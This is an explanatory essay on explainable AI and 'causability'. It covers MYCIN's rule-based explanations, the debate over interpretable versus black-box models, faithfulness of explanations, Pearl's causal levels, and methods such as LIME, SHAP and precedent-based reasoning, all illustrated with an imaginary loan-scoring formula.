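# Explainability, causability and counterfactual explanations of AI decisions in law and safety

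## What does it mean to explain an AI system's decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. Usually researchers want to explain a single output that affects somebody, such as a refused loan, a suggested diagnosis, or an estimate of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) traces the term to 2004 and its popularity to a later programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. It also lists four motives for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, to find a system's flaws, to make the system more accurate, or to learn something new from the patterns it has found.

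Researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compared more than a dozen sets of definitions and found that some researchers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms while others distinguish sharply between them. The most useful sense of *explainability* is close to the technical one in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019). In this sense, a system is explainable to the extent that someone can show which parts of its inputs and model mattered to an output, whether or not an observer understands them.

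### A loan decision anyone can check

A *model*, in this field, is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an output. The facts are its *input features*. Many models work in two steps: they compute a number, the *score*, and then compare it with a fixed cut-off, the *threshold*, to reach a decision. Suppose a bank decides on loans this way, with income and debt both in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debt

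The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 5 scores 40 − 10 = 30, and the bank refuses the loan.

The bank is imaginary, and its model is deliberately transparent. Anyone can redo the sum and check a proposed explanation of the refusal against what the model computed, which is seldom possible with real systems.

A *black box* is a model that people cannot check in this way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that may be simple but are kept secret by their owners. The two problems need different remedies. If the bank hid its formula, the formula would be a black box to the applicant, and the bank could fix that by publishing one line of arithmetic. Publishing a model that is too complicated helps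 much less, because even engineers who have every number in it may not understand it.

### From printed rules to numerical weights

Early AI programs had less of this problem. In 1972 researchers at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its builders got its if-then rules from medical experts. There were about 500 of them, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026). Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism was round and tested negative on the Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the question and asked the physician for any facts it still needed to apply them.

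MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored as readable rules, so explaining a conclusion took little more than printing them. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN answers that the fact will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (a negative Gram stain, a rod shape, an ability to live with or without oxygen) and prints Rule 037, which needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves up a level to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down, to the source of a fact. When the physician asks how the oxygen finding was established, the program cites Rule 027; for the Gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied the result. MYCIN produced these explanations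 from a record it kept during the consultation, which listed each goal, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or failed.

The method worked only for decisions made with rules. At first the programmers wrote the part that chose drugs as ordinary code, so the program could not justify its prescriptions the way it justified its diagnoses.

Even where the rules existed, printing them did not fully explain a system's decisions. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, and Clancey's surprise at "how little the facility could accomplish for a student". One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print that rule, but it did not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Without knowing the reason, a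 student cannot judge when an unusual case justifies breaking the rule. The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain in medical terms. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so the true answer to "why ask about this before that?" was often just the rule's number.

Physicians never used MYCIN routinely. Holzinger and colleagues suggest this may be because it was separate from their other systems and its rules took so much work to maintain. Later systems learned from data instead of using readable rules. A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes any rules, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. An engineer could disclose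 the whole model by printing out its weights, as MYCIN printed its rules, but a refused applicant could do nothing with the printout.

### Building the explanation in, or adding it afterwards

One response is to avoid such models and use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree or the loan formula. The alternative is a *post hoc explanation*, produced after the fact for a model that was not designed to be understood. Typically, a second, simpler procedure tests the model and estimates what influenced its decision, for instance by scoring how much each input contributed.

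Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and that their supposed loss of accuracy is mostly a myth. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 factors, yet it predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. Holzinger and colleagues see an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, and note that the best-performing methods are often the least transparent. Much of this disagreement comes from the data each side has in mind. Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tables of meaningful features, whereas Holzinger and colleagues write about medicine, including images of tissue. A loan application is a table of meaningful features, so a lender who defends a black box as more accurate needs to justify that claim.

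The label "interpretable" also needs checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language-processing network that weight some words more heavily than others. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output, and a *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For the refused applicant, a local explanation might be that income contributed 40 points, debt took away 10, and approval needed 40. A global one would be that each thousand of debt cancels two thousand of income. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that interviews with people who work with AI systems showed a need for both, sometimes with particular cases illustrating the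 general account.

A local explanation can mislead people who take it for a global one. "The bank refuses people who earn less than 50" is correct for everyone whose debt is 5. But someone who earns 45 and owes nothing scores 45 and gets the loan. The refused applicant would be giving bad advice by passing the rule on to a friend without debts.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what the model did. Persuasiveness, which researchers often call plausibility, is how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose a clerk tells the applicant that the bank refused because of two job changes in one year. The applicant may well accept this because it sounds like something a bank would care about, but the formula has no input for jobs.

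That error is easy to catch because the formula is visible. With a black box, a natural test is whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs, but Rudin shows why this is not enough. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. A second model that uses race could match most of its predictions, even though the first model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its reporters built an approximation that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too, though COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. And if an explanation matches the model only 90% of the time, the person reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

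Asking people whether they like an explanation measures its persuasiveness, not its faithfulness to how the model reached its output. Checking whether the explanation improves their decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from persuasiveness and faithfulness.

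Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a risk prediction. In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a language model's reasoning or an after-the-fact explanation accepted more of its answers as correct, including wrong ones. Explanations that gave reasons both for and against an answer misled them least.

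Perfect faithfulness is not a realistic demand either, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### Who asks, and what for

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what the person asking for it wants to do. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) organises the subject around these interests and needs, or "desiderata".

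The refused applicant wants to contest the decision or to find out how to get a better one. An explanation that lists the inputs may be enough to contest it. If the applicant really owes nothing and someone typed a 5, the correct score is 40 and the bank should have approved the loan. Such errors are common. Rudin calculates that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. Yet current explanations rarely meet the needs of the people affected by decisions, according to *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what AI novices want to know about algorithmic decisions.

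An expert user is in a different position, because the output is only advice and the user still has to decide. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg et al., 2025) describes a tool that predicts how long patients will need to stay in intensive care. When beds run out, coordinators use it to help choose whom to move to another ward. They need an explanation that helps them judge when to overrule the prediction. The tool's developer wants one that helps find the bug behind a wrong prediction.

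Regulators and safety certifiers care more about the system as a whole than about any one patient or applicant, and they want written evidence. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft engineering standard that covers loan recommendation systems, among others, and grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each audience. For certifiers, grade 1 requires documents on how the maker tested the system, and higher grades may require source code and details of the training data. Accident investigators need a record of events, and preferably of the system's internal decisions, before things went wrong, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. If the bank discovered that it had wrongly refused hundreds of people in one afternoon, a letter explaining each refusal to the applicant would be of little help to investigators, who would ask for the inputs as the system received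 them and the version of the formula then in use.

Different audiences can need incompatible explanations. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors expect may conflict with the simplicity end users want. The groups also overlap, since a loan officer may have to answer to a regulator and also explain a refusal to a customer.

Even an explanation that is faithful, complete and given to the right person can fail. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model much like the loan formula, a weighted sum of features. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people saw the weights. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at guessing what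 it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, when the model badly overpriced two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the mistake. The difference nearly disappeared once the researchers added a note that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

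Those participants could see the whole model on the screen. People can understand little of a system even when it discloses a great deal, which is why Holzinger and colleagues introduced the term "causability" for how far an explanation gives someone causal understanding.

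## What is causability, and how does it differ from explainability?

Causability is how well an explanation works for the person who receives it. In their 2019 article on medical AI, Holzinger and colleagues define it as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular setting. Their technical definition of explainability does not refer to how a person thinks about the problem.

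The definition of causability takes its wording from a 1998 standard for office equipment, *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard defines usability as how far particular users can reach particular goals with a product "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Holzinger and colleagues replaced the product with an explanation and the user's goals with causal understanding. In their analogy, causability measures the quality of explanations as usability measures the quality of use.

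Holzinger and colleagues also changed the meaning of one borrowed term, effectiveness. ISO defines it as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. If the goal is to copy a two-page document, an evaluator can count the spelling mistakes and missing words. Holzinger and colleagues define it as whether the explanation describes a statement in adequate detail. For them, efficiency is whether the explanation does so with little time and effort, and satisfaction is how satisfactory the explanation was for making the decision.

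ISO's version is safer to keep because it concerns what the user gets right, while the new version concerns what the explanation contains. A clerk might blame a refused loan on two recent job changes, although the bank's formula has no input for jobs. This explanation is quick, satisfying and detailed enough, so it could pass all three of the new version's tests. It would fail ISO's test of accuracy, because an applicant who believed it would wrongly expect a steady job to bring a better decision.

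### Matching a machine's model to a person's

Later in 2019, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, widened the definition from a "human expert" to any "user", which brings in people like the refused applicant. They also put the process of explanation into a formula. A *statement* is a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, that a person or a machine reaches about some unknown fact:

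s = f(r, k, c)

Here r stands for the representations of the fact, k for the knowledge that the person or machine already has, and c for the context. When the bank's program assesses an application, r is the pair of numbers 40 and 5, k is the formula, and c is the computer system that runs the program. When a loan officer assesses the same application, r is the file on the desk, c is the office, and k is years of experience, some of which the officer could not put into words.

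Ideally, the human and the machine would reach the same statement from the same model, and that statement would match the *ground truth*, meaning what is actually the case. This is difficult because the ground truth in medicine is often poorly defined, and because people tend to think in terms of causal mechanisms, whereas most machine-learning models rely on correlation or similarity.

Causability always refers to the human's model. If one physician explains a diagnosis to another, the explanation already rests on such a model, so in principle someone can measure its causability. For a machine's statement, this is possible only if the machine's model is itself causal or somebody has defined a mapping between it and the human's model. (The paper prints the symbol for the human's model in the first condition, but its remark that most machine-learning algorithms fail the condition makes sense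 only for the machine's model.) Since most machine-learning models are not causal, the mapping is usually needed.

Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, compares this to finding similar areas on two very different maps, rather than drawing a new one. The task is trivial for the loan formula, because "debt" in the formula is the same debt that the applicant has in mind. It is much harder for image networks. Holzinger describes a network from a cancer centre in Toronto that learned from 840,000 small images of tissue and reduced each one to 512 numbers. Nobody can picture a space with 512 dimensions, but the researchers found correlations between the network's learned features and tissue structures that pathologists recognise.

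A correlation like that is only the beginning of a mapping, since the network may use a structure for reasons no pathologist would accept. A closer match would also cover how the network uses the evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the example of prostate MRI, where radiologists rely on T2-weighted images for the transition zone and diffusion-weighted images for the peripheral zone. If a network's explanation shows that it relies on the same images for the same zones, a radiologist can compare its reasoning with the standard procedure.

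Even a good mapping does not guarantee understanding, because understanding also depends on what the person already knows and expects, as Holzinger notes. Holzinger and colleagues also point out that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions.

### What a pathologist sees in a liver biopsy

To show how complex a human explanation can be, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis. The patient had steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring in a pattern that suggested alcohol as the cause. The diagnosis ended with the question "History of alcohol abuse?"

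The pathologist afterwards listed about a dozen relevant findings. The sample contained ten portal fields, the patches of tissue around the liver's incoming vessels and bile ducts. The architecture was intact, with liver cells in regular plates one cell thick. Fatty change affected roughly 30% of the tissue. Cells in the centres of the lobules (the liver's small working units) had ballooned and contained clumps called Mallory-Denk bodies. White blood cells closely surrounded most of these ballooned cells. There was slight scarring near the veins, and a separate stain showed a little iron.

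The pathologist also described the general procedure for reading any liver biopsy. The pathologist first checks the number and size of the specimens, the quality of the staining and any tumour visible to the naked eye. At low magnification, the pathologist checks the architecture, looks for inflammation and dead tissue, and counts the portal fields, of which there should ideally be 10 to 15. At higher magnification, the pathologist works through a long checklist that includes bile ducts, cell nuclei, veins and types of scarring. Each item has a set of possible answers. For instance, the layer of cells bordering a portal field may be preserved, partly destroyed, mostly destroyed or missing. The findings for one patient are a selection of answers from this checklist.

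A *heat map*, a common way to explain an image network, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Holzinger and colleagues did not produce one for this slide. A heat map could colour the swollen cells, but it could not show that their swelling was what mattered, or that 30% of the tissue was fatty. Several of the findings, such as the intact architecture, are normal and help to rule out other diseases, but colouring healthy tissue would not show what had been ruled out. A heat map would also omit the patient's drinking history, because that is not in the image.

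Holzinger calls heat maps "mechanical explanations" and considers them a useful first step, but pathologists seem to want more. In *HiGATE*, which presents a system for analysing tissue images, five pathologists rated several kinds of explanation on 150 tissue patches. For diagnostic relevance, they gave heat maps from a standard method 2.6 out of 5 and gave the new system's explanations, which relate individual cells to the surrounding tissue, 4.1. However, these ratings of relevance don't measure what the pathologists understood.

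The human explanation contains hardly any causal statements either. According to Holzinger and colleagues, the findings contribute to the diagnosis through weights and causal relations in the pathologist's model, which comes from training and experience. The list works because the explanation they have in mind is between peers, rather than a teacher's explanation or a scientific one. A colleague who reads about swollen cells surrounded by white blood cells can supply the causal steps: alcohol injures the cells, the injury causes inflammation, and scarring follows. A first-year medical student would probably be as lost as the students Clancey tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. The list would therefore have high causability for the colleague but low causability for the student.

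### Three levels of causal question

Holzinger and colleagues explain what counts as causal understanding using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three levels, and give a medical question for each level.

- **Association** concerns what someone can learn by observing. The medical question is what a feature on a slide tells the pathologist about a disease. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is present.
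- **Intervention** concerns what happens if someone acts. If the physician recommends a treatment, will the patient be cured? The notation is P(y | do(x), z), where do(x) means that somebody sets x deliberately, and z is whatever else is known.
- **Counterfactuals** concern what would have happened otherwise. Was it the treatment that cured the patient? The notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

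The levels can give different answers from the same data. Holzinger and colleagues quote Pearl's example of people who take a medicine and recover faster, perhaps only because the people who could afford it would have recovered quickly anyway. As an invented example, suppose 100 rich and 100 poor patients have the same illness, and the medicine has no effect. Whether or not they take it, 90% of the rich patients and 50% of the poor patients recover. Because the medicine is expensive, 80 rich patients take it but only 20 poor patients do.

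Of the 100 patients who take the medicine, 72 rich and 10 poor patients recover, a recovery rate of 82%. Of the 100 who don't, 18 rich and 40 poor patients recover, a rate of 58%. At the level of association, the medicine looks very good. But at the level of intervention it makes no difference, because if a physician gave it to all 200 patients, 90 rich and 50 poor patients would recover, or 70%, and the rate would be the same if nobody took it.

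Answering counterfactual questions requires still more information. Suppose we know only that the recovery rate is 70% both with and without a medicine. We can't tell from this whether the medicine cured a particular woman who took it and recovered. It might do nothing for anyone, or it might cure ten patients and stop ten others from recovering, which would leave the rate unchanged.

Holzinger and colleagues want separate measures of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction at each level. An evaluator could then make "a specified level of causal understanding" concrete by stating in advance which kind of question the person should be able to answer. A model trained only to find patterns offers a basis for answering questions about association, but someone who uses its explanation to choose a treatment is asking about an intervention.

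### Whose property is it?

In the abstract of their 2019 article, Holzinger and colleagues treat explainability as a property of a system and causability as a property of a person. This conflicts with their definition of causability as the extent to which *an explanation* achieves something. Elsewhere in the article, they use the word for a measure of the interface between humans and AI, and propose causability as a new scientific field. Holzinger later called it a property of "human intelligence".

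Causability seems to depend on both the explanation and the person receiving it. Suppose the refused applicant receives two letters, one with the bank's formula and the other with thousands of network weights. Only the letter with the formula helps, even though the applicant is the same. The person matters too, because the formula would mean nothing to an applicant who could not do the arithmetic.

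A note in ISO's revised usability standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), had already explained that usability is the outcome of an interaction and "is not an attribute of a product", although a product's attributes can contribute to it. By the same reasoning, causability is the outcome of a particular person using a particular explanation for a particular purpose. The abstract is right only in the sense that the understanding happens in someone's head.

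Formal work on explanation supports this view. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) reviews a definition in which an explanation depends on what the recipient, or *agent*, already knows. The definition represents that knowledge as the set of situations the agent considers possible. Roughly, an explanation must guarantee the outcome in all of them.

The loan formula (income minus twice the debt, with approval at 40 or above) illustrates this. Suppose an applicant knows the formula and the recorded income of 40, but doesn't know whether the bank recorded a debt of 0 or 5. "Your debt is 5" then explains the refusal, because the score must be 30. Now suppose the applicant also doesn't know whether the recorded income is 40 or 50. A debt of 5 no longer guarantees a refusal, since an income of 50 would give a score of 40 and the bank would approve. The explanation therefore has to include the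 income too. The model and the decision are the same in both cases, and only the applicant's knowledge differs.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Causability concerns whether a person understands after receiving an explanation. Carloni and colleagues note that it is a different subject from *causality*, the relation between causes and effects, though the two are easily confused. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes the aim of causality as finding out which facts caused an effect, and the aim of an explanation as giving someone the information needed to establish this.

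A correct account of the causes does not ensure that users understand it. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out that people using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, still have to work out what the arrows imply for their task. In an experiment with 240 people, they compared two texts that stated the same causal facts, one as a direct explanation and the other as a story. The choice of text made the clearest difference when people had to decide which other variables to adjust for when estimating a total effect.

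An explanation can describe what caused a model's output without describing what causes the outcome the model predicts. Inside the bank's formula, the debt of 5 caused the refusal, because changing it to 0 raises the score to 40. This is true whether or not debt makes people default on loans. For example, illness might lead people both to borrow and to miss payments, in which case debt would only be a sign of illness.

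Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the predictive model from the causal model of the world. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, while a question about how the system weights its inputs concerns the predictive model. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. In a further test of *HiGATE*, shuffling the features of the cells that the system marked as most important reduced its accuracy by 61.3%, against 18.7% for randomly chosen cells. The paper says this confirms "causal links", but those links run from the cells to the system's predictions, and the test provides no evidence about what causes the disease. *From principles to practice*, on the governance of clinical AI, recommends that interfaces warn users about this distinction when they show how much each input contributed to an output.

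The 2019 definition of causability requires "causal understanding" but does not specify what must be understood. The three medical questions that Holzinger and colleagues attach to Pearl's levels concern causes in the world, namely diseases and treatments, while explainability, as they define it, concerns the model. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to know only what happened inside the model. A physician choosing a treatment needs to know about the disease, and could understand the model perfectly without learning anything about the disease. Any claim that an explanation has high causability should therefore state which causes the person came to understand.

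Karimi goes further and argues that all the main questions in explainable AI are causal, and that the true causal model would be both necessary and sufficient to answer them. The proof of sufficiency relies on defining an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. The argument concerns whether answers are correct, so even if Karimi is right, researchers would still have to find out whether people understand them.

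### Does the field need the word?

Other researchers have used "causability" differently from the definition. Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, studied news recommendations and treated causability as coming before explainability. Shin used the term to mean how far users can understand the explanations, and found that causability gives them "emotional confidence". But confidence is a poor sign of understanding, since explanations can also make people trust wrong answers.

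Elsewhere the word is used for a type of software. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a "causability system", whose explanations must be counterfactual and rest on a formal theory of causality. This comes close to using the word for whether an explanation states causal relations. The Austrian Science Fund's interview with Holzinger, *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, encourages the same reading by paraphrasing causability as "identifiability of causes". The review *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence* treats causability as something that algorithms should provide, through an interface where users can request explanations.

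Because "causability" has so many meanings, a plainer word might be better. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines explainability as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand it, and ties each explanation to a target group, a context and a goal. By that definition, a system that discloses everything without helping anyone understand it isn't explainable, so a second term is much less necessary. Researchers can also work on causal explanations without using the word "causability". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains image classifiers by calculating how changes to a concept would affect the output, and requires only that explanations be understandable and faithful.

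The best reason to keep the word "causability" is that "understandable" and "useful" both miss something. The clerk's story about job changes is understandable but false. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine are useful, but users learn nothing from them about why the system reached any answer. Causability rules out both cases if effectiveness includes accuracy. It also directs attention to the recipient of the explanation, whom developers often neglect. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*, most explanation systems are designed for developers or AI researchers. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records the related argument that an explanation that assumes a computer science background may help manufacturers and auditors but give a medical professional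 almost no insight.

These reasons justify using "causability" only for whether a particular person can correctly say what caused an output and what would have changed it. An explanation that is merely clear can be called "understandable".

Recent work has not settled on that narrow use. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, define causability as how far explanations help users form a causal understanding from purely correlational outputs. This is close to the original definition, but they also call causability a prerequisite for effective explainability, whereas Holzinger and colleagues use it to judge the explanations that explainable systems produce. To study trust, Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat, such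 as depression or panic disorder. The psychologists valued plots of the model's uncertainty, lists of the features for and against a prediction, and scores in a familiar clinical format. These can all help a clinician judge a prediction, but none identifies what caused the patient's condition.

Another study from the same month, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), stays closer to the idea of a measurement. It asked experts on skin disease to rate a model's explanations with the System Causability Scale, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller adapted from a usability questionnaire. One of its statements is that the explanations "helped me to understand causality", so the evidence for causal understanding is the experts' own opinion.

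## What kinds of explanation are there?

Published lists of explanation types can look incompatible, mostly because they sort explanations by different criteria. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, divide an explanation into the *explanandum* (what needs explaining), the *explanantia* (the information that explains it), and the relationship between them. In the loan example, the explanandum is the refusal. The explanantia might be the income of 40 and the debt of 5, and the bank's formula (income minus twice the debt, with approval at 40 or above) connects them to the refusal. Cabitza and colleagues sort explanations by the explanandum. Engineers usually sort them by the form of the explanantia, while lawyers and regulators care more about purpose and audience.

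### Attributions, surrogates and rules

A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the two most cited post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, work this way.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each of them, and looks for a simple model that gives similar outputs, especially for the copies closest to the original. In symbols:

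explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here x is the case, f is the black box, and g is a candidate from G, a family of simple models such as weighted sums. The sum runs over the altered copies, z. For each copy, LIME multiplies the squared difference between the two models' outputs by π_x(z), which is larger for copies closer to x. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance the number of features g uses.

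Applied to the bank's score, LIME would recover the formula, with a weight of 1 for income and −2 for debt. But if the user allows only one feature, the one LIME picks as most important depends on the size of the neighbourhood, even though the bank's formula stays the same. If the copies vary income and debt by up to 5 each, income moves the score by up to 5 and debt by up to 10, so LIME keeps debt. If the copies vary income by up to 20 and debt still by up to 5, income moves the score more, so LIME keeps income. *Counterfactuals and Causability* cites an experiment in which LIME's explanations varied in this way, and also with the random choice of copies.

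LIME's simple model is a *surrogate*, meaning that it imitates the black box. It is local because it only needs to be accurate near one case. A global surrogate imitates the whole model, as ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS did.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction (Rathi, 2019, *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*). SHAP guarantees that the shares add up to exactly this difference, but LIME doesn't.

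Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 4, and so scores 50 − 8 = 42. (Because the formula is a weighted sum, this is also the average score.) The refused applicant scored 30, so there are −12 points to divide. SHAP finds each feature's share by switching the features one at a time from the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's, in every possible order, and averaging the results:

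- With income first, the score falls from 42 to 32, and then debt takes it to 30.
- With debt first, the score falls from 42 to 40, and then income takes it to 30.

Income accounts for −10 and debt for −2 in both orders. The order can matter in models where one feature changes the effect of another, so SHAP averages over the orders.

An attribution like this depends on the person used for comparison. If that person earns 40 and owes nothing, income would account for 0 points and debt for −10. Saying that income contributed 40 points and debt took away 10 is also an attribution, with an implicit comparison to a person who has no income and no debt.

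An attribution can also be a poor guide to what the applicant should do. Paying off the debt would raise the score to 40 and win the loan, even though debt's attribution is only −2, compared with −10 for income. Debt gets a small share only because the average applicant owes nearly as much. If SHAP explained the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, debt's attribution would be 0. Switching the debt from 4 to 5 doesn't change the decision, whether it comes before or after the change in income, so income would take the full −1.

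Other methods produce rules. Anchor, an extension of LIME, gives if-then rules and reports their coverage, the range of cases to which they apply. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), which gives one rule for the actual decision and others for changes that would reverse it. For the refused applicant, the first rule might be "if income is 40 or less and there is any debt, refuse", and another "if income is 50 or more and debt is 5 or less, approve". Both rules are true of the formula. Each rule states its conditions, so it is harder to misapply than the claim that the bank refuses people who earn less than 50.

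### Examples and precedents

A bank could also explain the refusal by pointing to other cases. Prajescu and Confalonieri distinguish three kinds of example. A *factual* example is a past case with similar facts and the same outcome. The bank could say that it also refused someone who earned 42 and owed 6. A *semi-factual* example changes a fact without changing the outcome. The bank could say that it would still have refused this applicant with an income of 45. A *counterfactual* example makes the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. The bank could say that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been 0.

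Examples are easy to follow, but the reader has to work out the general pattern from them. Prajescu and Confalonieri think rules have an advantage here because they state the boundary between the two outcomes explicitly.

In law, a past case can be a reason for the decision, whereas technical lists of explanation types usually treat it as an illustration of how a model behaves. Lawyers in common-law countries argue from precedent, on the principle that a court should treat similar cases similarly and follow an earlier decision unless the new case differs significantly. They cite cases with the outcome they want, and cases with the opposite outcome to show how those differ from their client's.

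Prajescu and Confalonieri describe storing a precedent as three rules: one favours the plaintiff, one favours the defendant, and one gives priority to either of them when they conflict. The first two are *defeasible*, meaning that each holds unless something outweighs it. Suppose a complaints panel treats the original refusal as a precedent. An income of 40 favours approval, a debt of 5 favours refusal, and the debt takes priority. A later applicant who also owes 5 but earns 60 can argue that the precedent doesn't apply because their income is so much higher. (Their score of 50 under the formula also supports approval.) An applicant who earns 38 and owes 5 can't argue this.

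A precedent differs from an attribution because it gives people something to argue with. But the bank's formula does not use past cases, so a precedent cannot faithfully describe how it produced the score. It is closer to what Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a *justification*, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing the process behind it. Courts and complaints panels often need a justification, but a developer looking for a bug does not.

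Prajescu and Confalonieri go further and argue that methods based on argument are the best way to meet both the technical and the legal demands for transparency. They make a good case that these methods suit legal reasoning, where rules have exceptions and people contest them. But they list testing in real judicial settings as an open problem, so the claim that such explanations would work better in court remains a prediction.

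### What people ask when they ask "why?"

Miller's main subject is what people want from an explanation, which he thinks AI researchers have mostly guessed from their own intuitions. He reviews more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, concentrating on everyday explanations, which are about particular events. He concludes that these explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

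Explanations are *contrastive* because people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the actual event the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

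The foil can change the explanation. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who also earns 40 but owes nothing, and who got the loan. The answer to "Why me and not my neighbour?" is "because of your debt". Suppose too that the bank approved the same applicant last year, when the debt was also 5 but the income was 50. The answer to "Why this year and not last year?" is "because your income fell". Both answers correctly explain the same refusal.

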